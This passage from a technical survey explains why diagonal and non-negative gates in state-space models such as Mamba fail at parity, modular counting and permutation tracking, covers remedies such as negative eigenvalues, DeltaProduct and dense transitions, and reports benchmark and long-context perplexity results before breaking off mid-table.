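| Token | Length: × −1 at every token | Parity: × −1 at a 1, × 1 at a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |

The length column is a fixed recurrence with eigenvalue −1, and the parity column is a gated recurrence with a negative gate. Both multiply only by 1 or −1, which is exact in any number format, so they give the right answer at every length. Mamba can use neither, because its gates lie between 0 and 1.

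### Even length

Alsmann and colleagues extend the fixed solution to remainders after division by any m. The state has m places, one of which holds a 1. At every step a fixed matrix moves the 1 to the next place, or from the last place back to the first. For m = 3, the states are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and then (1, 0, 0) again. The 1 returns to its starting place every m steps, so its place after t steps depends only on the remainder when t is divided by m. For m = 2 the matrix swaps two numbers. Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so it contains the one-number solution. The same ring of places made a student fail to continue a fading signal, but this task needs a signal that repeats.

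Diagonal gates with non-negative entries can't do this at fixed precision. The proof feeds the model a string of identical symbols. The gate and the added term then stay the same at every step, so each component follows h_t = g h_(t-1) + b with g ≥ 0. Subtracting two successive steps gives

h_(t+1) − h_t = g (h_t − h_(t-1))

Since g is not negative, the changes never switch sign, so the component only rises, only falls or stays where it is. It has finitely many possible values, so it must eventually stop changing. Once every component in the first layer has stopped, the second layer also receives the same input at every step, and the argument applies again. The whole model's output is therefore constant beyond some length N. It gives the same answer for N and N + 1 symbols, and one of those answers is wrong. Rounding doesn't help, because it never reverses the order of two numbers. With g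 = −1 the changes alternate in sign, which lets the state go back and forth.

Sarrof and colleagues prove the same failure even when the arithmetic lets whole numbers grow without limit. A component with a gate of 1 can then count 1, 2, 3 and so on indefinitely. Their proof relies on the normalisation after the recurrence, which divides the state by its overall size. This sends the fastest-growing entries towards constant values and the others towards 0, so the output still converges. With a limited number of fractional bits, it becomes constant.

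### Parity of the 1s

Non-negative gates fail at parity for the same reason, since in a string made only of 1s the number of 1s is the length.

A fixed recurrence that multiplies its state by −1 at every step has a different problem, because the sign flips at the 0s as well as the 1s. Suppose it also adds 1 whenever it reads a 1. On the string 10 10 10, the state is then 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3. After each block it equals minus the number of blocks read so far, so the component acts as an ordinary counter.

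Sarrof and colleagues turn this observation into their Theorem 13, which says that no fixed SSM recognises parity at every length under these conditions:

- The transition ignores the input in every layer.
- Numbers have a constant number of fractional bits, while their whole part can grow.
- Every eigenvalue, real or complex, has an angle in the complex plane that is a rational number of degrees.

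The last condition makes it possible to choose a number of steps W after which every eigenvalue has turned through a whole number of circles. For eigenvalues at 180 and 120 degrees, W is 6. The proof uses strings of T blocks, each a 1 followed by W − 1 zeros. Over one block, each component is multiplied by a non-negative real number. If the layer below has settled into a repeating pattern, each block also adds the same amount to the component. Viewed once per block, the fixed recurrence therefore behaves like a non-negative gate that reads one repeated symbol. Its normalised output settles as T grows, even though the string's parity flips with each added block.

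Irrational angles have not been ruled out in principle, but Sarrof and colleagues expect that a solution using them would be very hard to find. Finite-precision numbers also can't represent such angles exactly.

To compute parity, a single diagonal layer therefore needs a gate that depends on the input and can be negative. In their 2024 survey of existing SSMs, Sarrof and colleagues found none whose gates have both properties.

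| Recurrence | Even length | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, with eigenvalue −1 | yes | no, under the conditions above |
| Diagonal gates, non-negative | no | no |
| Diagonal gates, −1 allowed | yes | yes |

Combining layers of the first two kinds gives the star-free languages plus the position modulo any number, which still doesn't include parity. Alsmann and colleagues think it likely that such combinations cannot recognise parity at fixed precision, since they found no mechanism for it, but they don't prove it. The overflow trick from the flip-flop task is a reason to doubt this, because a fixed update with capped intermediate sums can simulate any finite automaton, and parity needs only two states.

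### Counting the 1s and decoding the count

A model with non-negative gates can still fit parity on short strings. It can count the 1s with a gate of 1, as in the previous section, but its readout must then be high for even counts and low for odd counts.

A readout network of rectified linear units computes a piecewise linear function. To separate odd counts from even ones, this function must go down between 0 and 1, up between 1 and 2, and so on, changing direction once for every count except the first and last. Counts from 0 to 50 therefore need at least 49 bends. A network with one hidden layer has at most one bend per unit. The function is a straight line after its last bend and can cross the threshold at most once from there, so the answer eventually stops alternating.

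Depth makes bends cheaper. To decode counts from 0 to 8, a readout can fold the number line three times:

x → |x − 4| → |x − 2| → |x − 1|

where each x stands for the result of the step before. The result is 1 for every even count and 0 for every odd one. Each fold takes two units, and one more fold doubles the range. But 9 comes out as 2, 10 as 3 and 11 as 4, so a threshold of 0.5 calls every count above 8 even.

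Normalisation makes decoding harder still. If the state holds the count n and a constant 1, dividing both by the length of the vector turns the constant into about 1/n. That entry changes by 0.0004 between counts of 50 and 51, and by only 0.0001 between 100 and 101. According to Sarrof and colleagues, non-negative gates can count without limit but not modulo a number because reading a remainder from an unbounded integer is very hard for the usual nonlinear functions.

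Mamba's parity results in their 27-language test, where training strings had at most 50 symbols, fit this picture.

| Mamba layers | Accuracy at 1–50 | Accuracy at 51–100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 80.1% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 16.7% |

More layers would allow more bends, which could explain why depth helps so much within the training lengths. But the experiment does not show what the models learned, so counting followed by decoding is only a plausible explanation.

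*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer with log precision can add up its inputs modulo any prime by counting, using eight layers at every length. Some of its attention heads count how often each value has occurred, and later layers compute the remainders from these counts. It is an open question whether gated linear layers with non-negative eigenvalues could also compute remainders from a count at log precision.

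### Blocks and negative eigenvalues

*Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (Fan, Chi and Rudnicky, 2023) introduced the first remedy, a linear recurrence with small dense blocks that depend on the input. In the paper's experiments, it was the only linear recurrence that extrapolated to longer strings on regular-language tasks such as sums and modular arithmetic.

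Blocks of this kind can apply the moving-1 matrix at some inputs and not others. A block of two numbers solves parity by swapping them at each 1 and leaving them alone at each 0. A block of three counts the 1s modulo 3 by rotating its entries at each 1. In both cases the state contains only 0s and 1s, so it doesn't decay or accumulate rounding error.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues made a smaller change in 2025, in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*. They kept the designs of Mamba and DeltaNet but widened the range of the eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1]. In DeltaNet the transition is

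I − β k kᵀ

where the model computes the vector k, of length 1, and the number β from the current token. The transition multiplies the part of the state that lies along k by 1 − β and leaves the rest unchanged. With β between 0 and 1, it can only keep that part, shrink it or erase it. If β can go up to 2, it can also reverse the sign. For parity, the model uses the same k throughout, sets β to 2 at a 1 and to 0 at a 0, and writes nothing after the first token.

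With the wider range, both models learned parity and did better on other state-tracking tasks. The remedy keeps the state the same size but replaces the growing count with a single number that only changes sign, so longer strings do not give the readout larger values.

### Which remainders a diagonal gate can count

Nowak and colleagues (2026) show what negative gates can represent in floating-point arithmetic. Multiplying a single component by a positive number, adding a constant and rounding all preserve the order of any two values, though rounding may make them equal. Multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. Any sequence of tokens therefore either preserves or reverses the order of the component's values.

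Counting modulo m requires the state to cycle through m different values. Suppose a sequence of tokens permutes a finite set of state values. If it preserves their order, it leaves each value in place. If it reverses their order, it swaps the largest with the smallest, the second largest with the second smallest and so on, and applying it again restores the original values. Neither case allows a cycle longer than 2, so one layer can count modulo 2 but not modulo 3 or 4.

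Two layers can count modulo 4, like a two-digit binary counter. The lower layer flips at every 1, and the upper layer flips only when the lower one returns to even.

| 1s read | Lower layer | Upper layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

Each extra layer doubles the modulus. Since every layer contributes cycles of length 1 or 2, no number of layers gives a count modulo 3, or modulo any number that isn't a power of two. (The paper's abstract extends its positive result for integer arithmetic to every even modulus, but its own corollary rules out 6, for example, because a count modulo 6 would also give the count modulo 3.)

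A recurrence can compute parity without a negative gate if it uses unsigned integers that wrap around on overflow. Nowak and colleagues give an example with 4-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 15. The state starts at 15, and every 1 adds 8. Since 15 + 8 = 23 wraps around to 7, and 7 + 8 = 15, the state is 15 after an even number of 1s and 7 after an odd number. The gate is 1 for both symbols, so this is a fixed recurrence. It doesn't contradict Theorem 13, which assumes that whole numbers can grow without limit. With wraparound, one component of p bits can count modulo any power of two up to 2^p, but still not modulo 3.

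The ordering argument does not apply to complex gates, because points in a plane have no order for a rotation to preserve or reverse. Sarrof and colleagues start the state at 1, then multiply it by a gate of e^(2πi/k) for each 1 in the input and a gate of 1 for each 0. Each 1 in the input turns the state through 1/k of a circle, so the state's direction gives the number of 1s modulo k.

Several such components in one layer can track any finite commutative group, which is a set of reversible updates whose order doesn't matter. Every such group is a combination of cycles, and the layer needs one component for each cycle. Two light switches, for example, need two components, each turning half a circle when its switch flips. The product of diagonal gates doesn't depend on their order, which suits these tasks but not the shuffles in the next section. Rotating gates combined with flip-flop layers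 can represent every regular language known to lie in TC⁰, a class of problems that shallow circuits can solve.

Rotations are less robust than sign flips. Rotating by a third of a circle requires √3/2, which has no exact decimal or binary form. If the model stores it as 0.87, each turn is off by about 0.11 degrees. After roughly 530 1s the error reaches 60 degrees, halfway to the next direction, and the readout starts to give wrong remainders. Storing more digits delays these errors. The three-number block avoids them because it only moves a 1 between places.

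### Cycles without negative eigenvalues

The results so far suggest that counting modulo a number requires negative or complex eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues proved a version of this rule for parity that also covers dense transitions, assuming exact multiplication. In 2026, *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* showed that the rule has exceptions when transitions are not diagonal.

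One exception comes from rounding. The paper uses a DeltaNet with β = 1 and k = (−3/5, 4/5), and stores every number as a multiple of 1/25. The transition is then

(1/25) × [16, 12; 12, 9]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Its eigenvalues are 0 and 1. In exact arithmetic, applying it a second time would change nothing. With rounding after each multiplication, however, two states alternate. The table gives them in units of 1/25.

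| Old state | Products before rounding | Products after rounding | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 8) | 5.76 + 3.84 and 4.32 + 2.88 | 6 + 4 and 4 + 3 | (10, 7) |
| (10, 7) | 6.40 + 3.36 and 4.80 + 2.52 | 6 + 3 and 5 + 3 | (9, 8) |

The difference between the two entries alternates between 1 and 3, so a threshold of 2 separates even lengths from odd ones. The paper states this result for strings of a single symbol, but it carries over to parity because a token with β = 0 leaves the state unchanged.

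The ordering argument doesn't rule this out. This transition also preserves order, in the sense that raising both entries never lowers either result, but (9, 8) and (10, 7) can't be ranked because (10, 7) has the larger first entry and (9, 8) has the larger second. Two separate components, each with its own ordered values, could not move a unit back and forth between them in this way.

A cycle of this kind depends on the number format, the order of operations and the starting state. The paper gives a second example with two decimal places, in which (0.12, 0.15) and (0.11, 0.16) alternate, so the effect isn't limited to 25ths. Neither example shows that such cycles occur in the floating-point formats that models use in training.

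The other exception needs no rounding at all. It uses two symbols with the transitions

A(a) = [1, 1; 0, 1] and A(b) = [1, 0; −1, 1]

Both eigenvalues of each matrix are 1. Reading ab applies the product A(b)A(a) = [1, 1; −1, 0], whose eigenvalues are complex numbers at angles of 60 and −60 degrees. Starting from (1, 0), the states after each ab are

(1, −1), (0, −1), (−1, 0), (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 0)

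The state returns to its start after six repetitions, so the readout can distinguish even from odd numbers of repetitions. This distinction is needed to recognise strings of repeated abab, a language on which Mamba scored 0%. All the numbers involved are −1, 0 or 1, so the arithmetic is exact.

This works because multiplying matrices does not, in general, multiply their eigenvalues. Diagonal gates do multiply eigenvalue by eigenvalue, so a product of non-negative diagonal gates stays non-negative over any block of tokens. But dense matrices that don't commute can produce a rotation when multiplied, even if none of them rotates on its own. A layer that builds its transition for one token as a product of such matrices can also recognise even length in exact arithmetic.

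In exact arithmetic, a single linear transition with non-negative real eigenvalues can't make the state cycle when the same token repeats, whether the transition is diagonal or dense. At finite precision, the impossibility proofs cover only diagonal gates. The paper also proves that DeltaNet with non-negative eigenvalues can recognise every star-free language, but exactly which other regular languages it can recognise is unknown.

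The paper's training experiments prompted this second look at the question. In its soluble task, each update either adds a number to a variable modulo some N or sets the variable to a new constant. The models had 275 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates, then tested on up to 64,000. Gated DeltaNet generalised perfectly with eigenvalues in [0, 1] as well as in [−1, 1], while transformers failed beyond the training lengths. Setting a variable to a constant resets the count, but each sequence contains at most 64 constants, so the longest sequences average about a thousand additions between resets. Gated DeltaNet therefore kept track of remainders over long stretches without negative eigenvalues. The theorems show that this is possible, but the experiment does not show whether the trained models rely on rounding, products of transitions or something else.

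The paper also uses sensitivity to gauge how often such tasks come up in practice. Sensitivity is the share of steps in a program at which changing a variable's value could change the final result. Parity has the maximum sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer. In the paper's benchmark, the median sensitivity was 0.76 for the soluble tasks and 0.08 for tasks that only overwrite variables with constants. Real Python functions from a code-understanding benchmark spanned the whole range, with peaks at both ends. The paper takes this as a sign that understanding code requires periodic state tracking. The evidence is indirect, because an ordinary running total is also sensitive to every number added to it but involves no remainder.

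## Composing permutations

In parity and in counting modulo a number, the order of the updates makes no difference. For shuffles it does. Suppose objects A, B and C stand in positions 1, 2 and 3. Swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives a different result from the same two swaps in the other order:

ABC → BAC → BCA

ABC → ACB → CAB

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. In the standard task, the model reads a sequence of permutations and reports, at each position, the arrangement produced so far. Three objects have 6 arrangements and five have 120, so a finite automaton can solve the task by looking up each new arrangement in a table. The permutations of n objects form a group called S_n. A5 is the subgroup of S_5 containing the 60 permutations that an even number of swaps can produce.

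Everyday tasks can require composing permutations. Merrill and colleagues show that in a chess notation that gives only the source and target squares, twelve moves can swap two black pieces and leave the rest of the board unchanged, with White using its six moves to shuttle one piece back and forth. A model that can follow every such game must therefore be able to compose permutations, and so must one that can follow any Python program whose lines swap entries of a list.

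### Constant-depth circuits

Merrill and colleagues prove a limit on both fixed and diagonal recurrences by examining how far a computation can be made parallel. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1. In NC¹, the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger, but this is unproven. Barrington proved in 1989 that composing permutations of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so TC⁰ circuits can do it only if the two classes are equal.

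The proof uses the unrolled sum. In a fixed recurrence, the weight on an old token is a power of one matrix. With diagonal gates, it is a separate product of numbers for each component. Constant-depth circuits can compute both kinds of weight at log precision and add up the resulting terms. They can therefore compute any fixed number of layers of either kind. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no S4 or Mamba model of fixed depth can compose permutations of five objects at every length. The argument does not extend to dense gates, because it does not provide a constant-depth method for multiplying a long list of different matrices.

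The theorem assumes that the unrolled sum and the step-by-step update give the same result. Ordinary rounding makes the two results differ only slightly, but an update that caps its intermediate sums can make them completely different. The fixed update of Nowak and colleagues uses this capping, so it can simulate any automaton without contradicting the theorem.

### Stacks of diagonal gates

Permutations of fewer than five objects are easier, and a stack of diagonal layers with complex gates can track them. Three objects need two layers. If the three positions are arranged on a ring, every permutation consists of turning the ring by zero, one or two places and, in half of the cases, then swapping positions 1 and 2. For example, swapping positions 2 and 3 is the same as turning by one place (ABC → CAB) and then swapping positions 1 and 2 (CAB → ACB).

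The lower layer holds a sign that flips whenever a token includes the swap. The upper layer adds up the turns but subtracts a turn if the sign was negative before the token arrived.

| Token | Turn | Swap of 1 and 2 | Sign | Total turn | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 1 | 0 | ABC |
| swap 1 and 2 | 0 | yes | −1 | 0 | BAC |
| swap 2 and 3 | 1 | yes | 1 | −1 | BCA |

In the other order, the turn of one place comes while the sign is still positive, so the total is +1 and the arrangement is CAB. Both layers are diagonal. The lower layer multiplies its state by 1 or −1, and the upper layer rotates a complex number by 120 degrees in a direction that depends on the lower layer.

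Shakerinava and colleagues make this idea exact for gates of this kind at finite precision. A stack of k layers can track a group if and only if the group has a "subnormal series of length k, with Abelian factors". That is, the group can be built up in k stages, each of which adds only updates that commute with one another once the earlier stages are ignored. S3 takes two stages, the turns and then the swap, and S4 takes three. A single layer can track only commutative groups. S5 and A5 have no such series of any length.

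A short sequence of tokens shows where the stages come from. Apply a permutation x, then y, then undo x, then undo y. In a diagonal layer the gates for x and for undoing x cancel whatever stands between them, so the product of all four gates is 1. With three objects, such sequences can still turn the ring, and an upper layer has to track those turns. The turns commute, so repeating the trick with turns alone changes nothing and two layers are enough. With five objects, the trick produces all of A5, and repeating it inside A5 produces all of A5 again. However many layers the model has, there is always something left to track. (The additive term in the update complicates this picture but, by the theorem, does not change the outcome.)

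*Yggdrasil* (Santoni, 2026) proves, without the conjecture about circuits, that no stack of diagonal layers with finitely many reachable states can track A5, even if each layer's gates depend on the token and the states of all the layers below. The result from Merrill and colleagues relies on the conjecture but also covers log precision, where the number of possible states grows with input length.

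### One dense layer

A dense gated layer avoids all of this because its matrix can move values between entries. Merrill and colleagues prove that one such layer can follow any automaton on inputs of any length. They use the construction from the introduction, in which each symbol's matrix moves a single 1 to the entry for the next state. A special opening token writes the 1, and no later token writes anything.

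For S5 this takes 120 entries, but Santoni needs only five. The state starts at zero and represents the difference between a shuffled copy of v = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and v itself. For a token with permutation matrix P, the update is

h_t = P h_(t-1) + P v − v

All five entries of v are different, so the state identifies the whole arrangement. A linear readout can find the arrangement by adding v back and taking the dot product of the result with each of the 120 shuffled copies of v. The copies all have the same norm, so the dot product is largest for the correct one. Every number fits in an 8-bit integer, and the result is exact for inputs of any length.

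### The depth experiments of 2024

Merrill and colleagues tested their theory on three groups with 60 elements each: A5, Z60 (addition modulo 60), and A4 × Z5, which combines the even permutations of four objects with a count modulo 5. A4 × Z5 is not commutative but lies within TC⁰. They trained models to give the running product at every position. For each sequence length, they recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy, counting a sequence as correct only if every position was right.

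A classical recurrent network and a dense gated version of S4 needed only one layer, whatever the group or sequence length. On the two non-commutative groups, longer sequences required more layers in S4, Mamba and a transformer, and the transformer needed at least as many as S4 or Mamba.

The A5 result matches the theorem's prediction. The A4 × Z5 result was more puzzling, and Merrill and colleagues left open whether the models could not represent a solution or failed to learn one. For Mamba, the star-free theorem of Sarrof and colleagues suggests that the model could not represent one. All these groups, even Z60, contain updates that cycle, and non-negative diagonal gates cannot track these cycles at every length at fixed precision. Each model was tested at the length it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't measure length generalisation.

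### Tests on longer sequences

*On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (Terzić, Hersche et al., 2024) makes a dense layer practical to train. Its model, SD-SSM, holds a dictionary of 5 to 20 dense matrices. At each step, the model uses the current token to compute a weighted average of these matrices, then rescales the columns of the result to keep the state from growing. After training on sequences of up to 40 steps, one layer tracked A5 with 100% accuracy on sequences of up to 500 steps, while a single complex diagonal layer scored 8.3%.

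Even very short training sequences can be enough. In a second experiment, the models started from a random arrangement and learned to predict the arrangement after a few steps. The table gives the best accuracy of three runs, in per cent, on sequences of length up to 500.

| Training length | SD-SSM | LSTM | Classical recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.5 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 66.9 | 26.1 |
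| 6 | 97.2 | 97.6 | 85.4 |
| 7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 99.4 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |

Terzić and colleagues used sequences of up to 40 steps for validation, so the models got some indirect help from longer inputs. Replacing SD-SSM's linear readout with a small neural network lowered its best accuracy on modular arithmetic from 99.9% to 71.9%. The best of 96 Mamba runs on that task reached 91.6% within the training lengths and fell to chance beyond them.

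In the same study, Terzić and colleagues isolated the effect of the order of actions by comparing two automata with 60 states. Both have a switch and a ring of 30 places, and the two actions are flipping the switch and moving along the ring. The actions are independent in C2 × C30, but in D30 flipping the switch reverses the direction of later moves. They trained single complex diagonal layers on sequences of up to 90 steps and measured percentage accuracy on lengths up to 600.

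| Additive term | Readout | C2 × C30 | D30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | linear | 100 | 8.35 |
| no | nonlinear | 87.6 | 8.35 |
| yes | linear | 65.8 | 11.3 |
| yes | nonlinear | 81.7 | 61.0 |

Without the additive term, the final state is the starting state multiplied by all the gates, so it cannot depend on their order. The additive term makes order matter, and with a nonlinear readout the layer fits D30 at the training lengths, but it does not extrapolate well to longer inputs. SD-SSM scored 100% on both tasks. By the criterion of Shakerinava and colleagues, two diagonal layers could track D30, but adding layers did not help, so the failure is one of training. Shakerinava and colleagues also found that stacks of diagonal layers often fail to learn non-commutative groups that they can represent, such as the shuffles of three objects described in the introduction.

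### DeltaProduct

Between diagonal and dense transitions lies the DeltaNet transition I − β k kᵀ. If k is (1, −1)/√2 and β is 2, which requires the wider eigenvalue range, this matrix is

I − 2 k kᵀ = [0, 1; 1, 0]

DeltaNet can swap one pair of numbers in its state per token, but a permutation of n objects can take up to n − 1 swaps. *DeltaProduct* (2025) therefore multiplies several transition matrices of DeltaNet's form together for each token. Using more of these factors brings the overall transition closer to a fully dense one.

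One layer with four factors can track S5. In *Complex KDA*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) prove that three factors are not enough if transitions never lengthen the state and the state takes finitely many values. Their design starts from Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which multiplies a DeltaNet factor by a separate gate for each component. Allowing negative gates adds a second reflection, and two reflections make a rotation. One such layer can track S3, S4 and A5, but not S5.

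After training on sequences of up to 32 steps, one layer of Complex KDA extrapolated well on S3 and fairly well on S4, where accuracy fell at long lengths. If only the gate or only β had the wider range, the score on S3 stayed near 0.2, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. A model that tracked only whether the number of swaps was odd or even would score exactly 0.2. On A5, standard training failed, and only a smaller model that started close to the hand-built solution learned to extrapolate. That model also had a different training schedule, so its starting point may not fully explain the result.

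Terzić, Menet and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap for Gated DeltaProduct in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models*. They trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 40 steps and tested them on up to 256. They also varied the number of different permutations that could appear in the input, each of which the model has to learn. Their model, PD-SSM, uses transition matrices with a single non-zero entry per column. The table gives the best accuracy of three runs, in per cent.

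| Group | Permutations in the input | Gated DeltaProduct, four factors | PD-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| A5 | 6 | 92.5 | 100 |
| A5 | 12 | 60.5 | 100 |
| S5 | 4 | 88.7 | 100 |
| S5 | 8 | 57.4 | 100 |
| S5 | 32 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Four factors can represent every task in the table, so the decline in the middle column comes from training. A second layer hardly changed the results. A two-layer complex diagonal model scored 15.5% on the easiest task. On the hardest task, both models in the table did about as well as guessing.

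### Errors that a linear update cannot repair

Nonlinear recurrences have an advantage on long sequences. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trained models to track three objects on sequences of 128 steps and tested them on sequences of up to 512. Gated DeltaNet did not learn the task. Gated DeltaProduct with two factors, which can represent the task, was almost perfect up to length 256 and then became less accurate. A GRU and M²RNN, the paper's own nonlinear recurrence, scored at least 99.5% at every length.

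A small error in β could produce this pattern. Suppose a DeltaNet layer tracks two objects by the difference between two numbers and has learned β = 1.99 instead of 2. Each swap then multiplies the difference by −0.99. After 128 swaps, 28% of it is left, which a readout can learn to handle, but after 512 swaps only 0.6% is left. A transition that never lengthens the state can't restore the difference. M²RNN passes part of its state through tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1, at every step:

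Z_t = tanh(H_(t-1) W + k_t v_tᵀ)

H_t = f_t H_(t-1) + (1 − f_t) Z_t

With suitable weights, a value that has drifted to 0.95 moves back towards its proper level at the next step. Mishra and colleagues didn't test whether this is why M²RNN extrapolates, and their comparison covers only three objects. SD-SSM, which is linear, was accurate on A5 at more than twelve times its training length, so drift isn't inevitable.

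Santoni compared models on five tasks: S5, A5, parity, moving around a ring, and modular arithmetic in which multiplication comes before addition. The LSTM and the GRU solved all five. DeltaProduct with four factors solved four, the most of any existing model that trains in parallel. One reason these parallel models fall short is that a layer cannot store the first symbol of a sequence and then ignore later copies of it if its transition depends only on the current token, its state takes finitely many values, and its transitions never lengthen that state. Santoni's own model solved all five. Each of its layers chooses the transition from the token and the state of the layer below, so each layer remains linear in its own state and the model still trains in parallel.

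### Swaps in program code

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so they rarely see the correct state at every step. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, recreate this condition with Python sessions in which commands shuffle five variables and occasional print statements reveal part of the current arrangement. They trained 280-million-parameter models on sessions of 8 to 64 commands, with a print after every one to eight commands. In all five runs, DeltaNet with eigenvalues in [−1, 1] learned the task and extrapolated to both longer sessions and sparser prints. DeltaNet with eigenvalues in [0, 1] and a transformer did not learn it.

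Siems and colleagues also found that the trained DeltaNet relies on one head in one layer to do the tracking (a head is one of several recurrences that run side by side). That head set β close to 2 for most tokens. Restricting it to β ≤ 1 destroyed the model's accuracy, while restricting any other head in the layer had no effect.

Real code is harder because a reader doesn't always know what a command did. If a program swaps two variables with probability 1/2, the model has to keep a probability for each arrangement. A later print rules out some arrangements, and the remaining probabilities must then be scaled up until they add to 1 again. A linear update can set the excluded entries to zero, but it can't rescale the rest, because the scaling factor depends on the state and the gate depends only on the input. The total therefore shrinks at every such print. If the total starts at 1 and each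 print halves it, the state reaches zero at the 150th print in 32-bit arithmetic and at the 25th in 16-bit arithmetic. A nonlinear recurrence can rescale the state after each print.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* introduced StateBench in November 2026, which also presents the task as operations on variables. It has four levels. In the easiest, variables never change after their first assignment. In the second, updates overwrite them with constants, and in the third, updates add numbers to them modulo N (the task discussed in the previous section). In the hardest, updates swap two variables or set one to a constant. The lower levels are edited copies of the hardest, with the same number of variables and updates in the same positions, so differences in accuracy come from the kind of update.

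In the tests on the hardest level, the models again trained on 8 to 256 updates.

| Model | Training lengths | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | not fully learned | failed |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues in [0, 1] | learned | accuracy fell at once |
| Gated DeltaNet, eigenvalues in [−1, 1] | learned | accurate to about ten times the training length |

At fixed precision, Gated DeltaNet with the wider range can in theory solve every task in the benchmark at any length if the input begins with a fixed prefix. In practice, both versions generalised perfectly to the longest sequences, of 64,000 updates, on the three easier levels, but the wider-range version failed well before that length on harder tasks.

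Language models without special training did much worse. Olmo 3, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, and its hybrid version, which mixes attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, did no better than guessing on swaps at any length. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well on the two easiest levels, but on the two hardest their accuracy fell almost to zero as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

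### The cost in speed

If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a model that composes permutations of five objects at every length cannot run in constant depth, however many processors it has. Merging transitions comes close to constant depth, but with N state components each merge takes about N³ multiplications if the transitions are dense and about N if they are diagonal.

For SD-SSM with 64 components, merging was slightly slower than running step by step on sequences of 64 tokens (1.91 seconds against 1.82 for one training pass on a batch of 16). At 512 tokens it was almost three times faster (26.7 seconds against 77.3). Terzić and colleagues designed PD-SSM to avoid the N³ operations in each merge. Its matrices have one non-zero entry per column, and so does the product of any two of them. The model therefore stores only the row and value of each entry, and a merge takes a number of operations proportional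 to N. In their timings, PD-SSM scaled far better than SD-SSM as the state grew, but it was slower than a diagonal model because it has to compute the positions of the entries.

DeltaProduct needs another update per token for each extra factor. Complex KDA uses only one factor and ran at 96 to 97% of the speed of ordinary KDA, although DeltaProduct with two factors was also competitive in that test.

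M²RNN must process the sequence one step at a time. Mishra and colleagues consider the Newton method of Danieli and colleagues impractical for M²RNN at scale, because the method needs a lot of memory unless the transitions are diagonal, and diagonal transitions would remove the mixing that makes the model expressive. They use the layer sparingly instead. In a model that also contains attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, replacing one recurrent layer with M²RNN kept training speed within 6% of the original and improved accuracy about as much as replacing all the recurrent layers.

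## Pretrained language models on texts longer than their training length

The models in the last nine sections were mostly small and were tested on exact tasks. Language models learn from ordinary text, usually in sequences much shorter than the documents people later give them. On those documents, the state could grow past the range seen in training, as it does in counting, or run out of capacity, as it does in copying.

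### Perplexity past the training length

The public Mamba models were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. *Mamba Modulation* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the models' perplexity on PG19, a collection of old books.

| Model | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4 billion parameters | 9.67 | 10.23 | 11.43 | 17.46 | 59.77 | 444 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | 8.66 | 9.42 | 22.78 | 91.43 | 202 | 509 |
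| Mamba-2, 1.3 billion | 9.52 | 10.54 | 25.49 | 115.65 | 634 | 1,479 |

A perplexity of 1,479 means the model is as uncertain as if it were guessing among 1,479 equally likely tokens. All three models handle texts twice their training length but fail by 64K tokens.

For the Mamba-2 model, Lu and colleagues recorded the largest state norm in any layer. It stayed near 160 up to 4K, jumped to 876 at 8K and then levelled off at about 1,200. Perplexity kept rising after that, but this is weaker evidence against the state's size as the cause than it seems. Perplexity averages over the whole text, so the good early positions make the later ones look better than they are. The perplexity of a text is the geometric mean of the perplexities of its two halves. If each longer text begins with the shorter one, the second half's perplexity is therefore the square of the whole text's, divided by the first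 half's.

| Text length | Largest state norm | Perplexity, whole text | Perplexity, second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 166 | 10.5 | 12 |
| 8K | 876 | 25.5 | 62 |
| 16K | 1,241 | 116 | 525 |
| 32K | 1,202 | 634 | about 3,480 |
| 64K | 1,243 | 1,479 | about 3,450 |

On this reading, the predictions get worse until about 16,000 tokens and then stay equally bad, much as the state grows and then stops growing. The evidence comes from one model and doesn't prove that the large state causes the errors.

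### One component with a gate near 1

A single component is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose every token adds 1 and the gate has the constant value a. After t tokens the state is

(1 − a^t) / (1 − a)

which levels off at 1/(1 − a).

| Gate | State at 2,048 | State at 16,384 | State at 65,536 | Share of a token left after 1,000 more |
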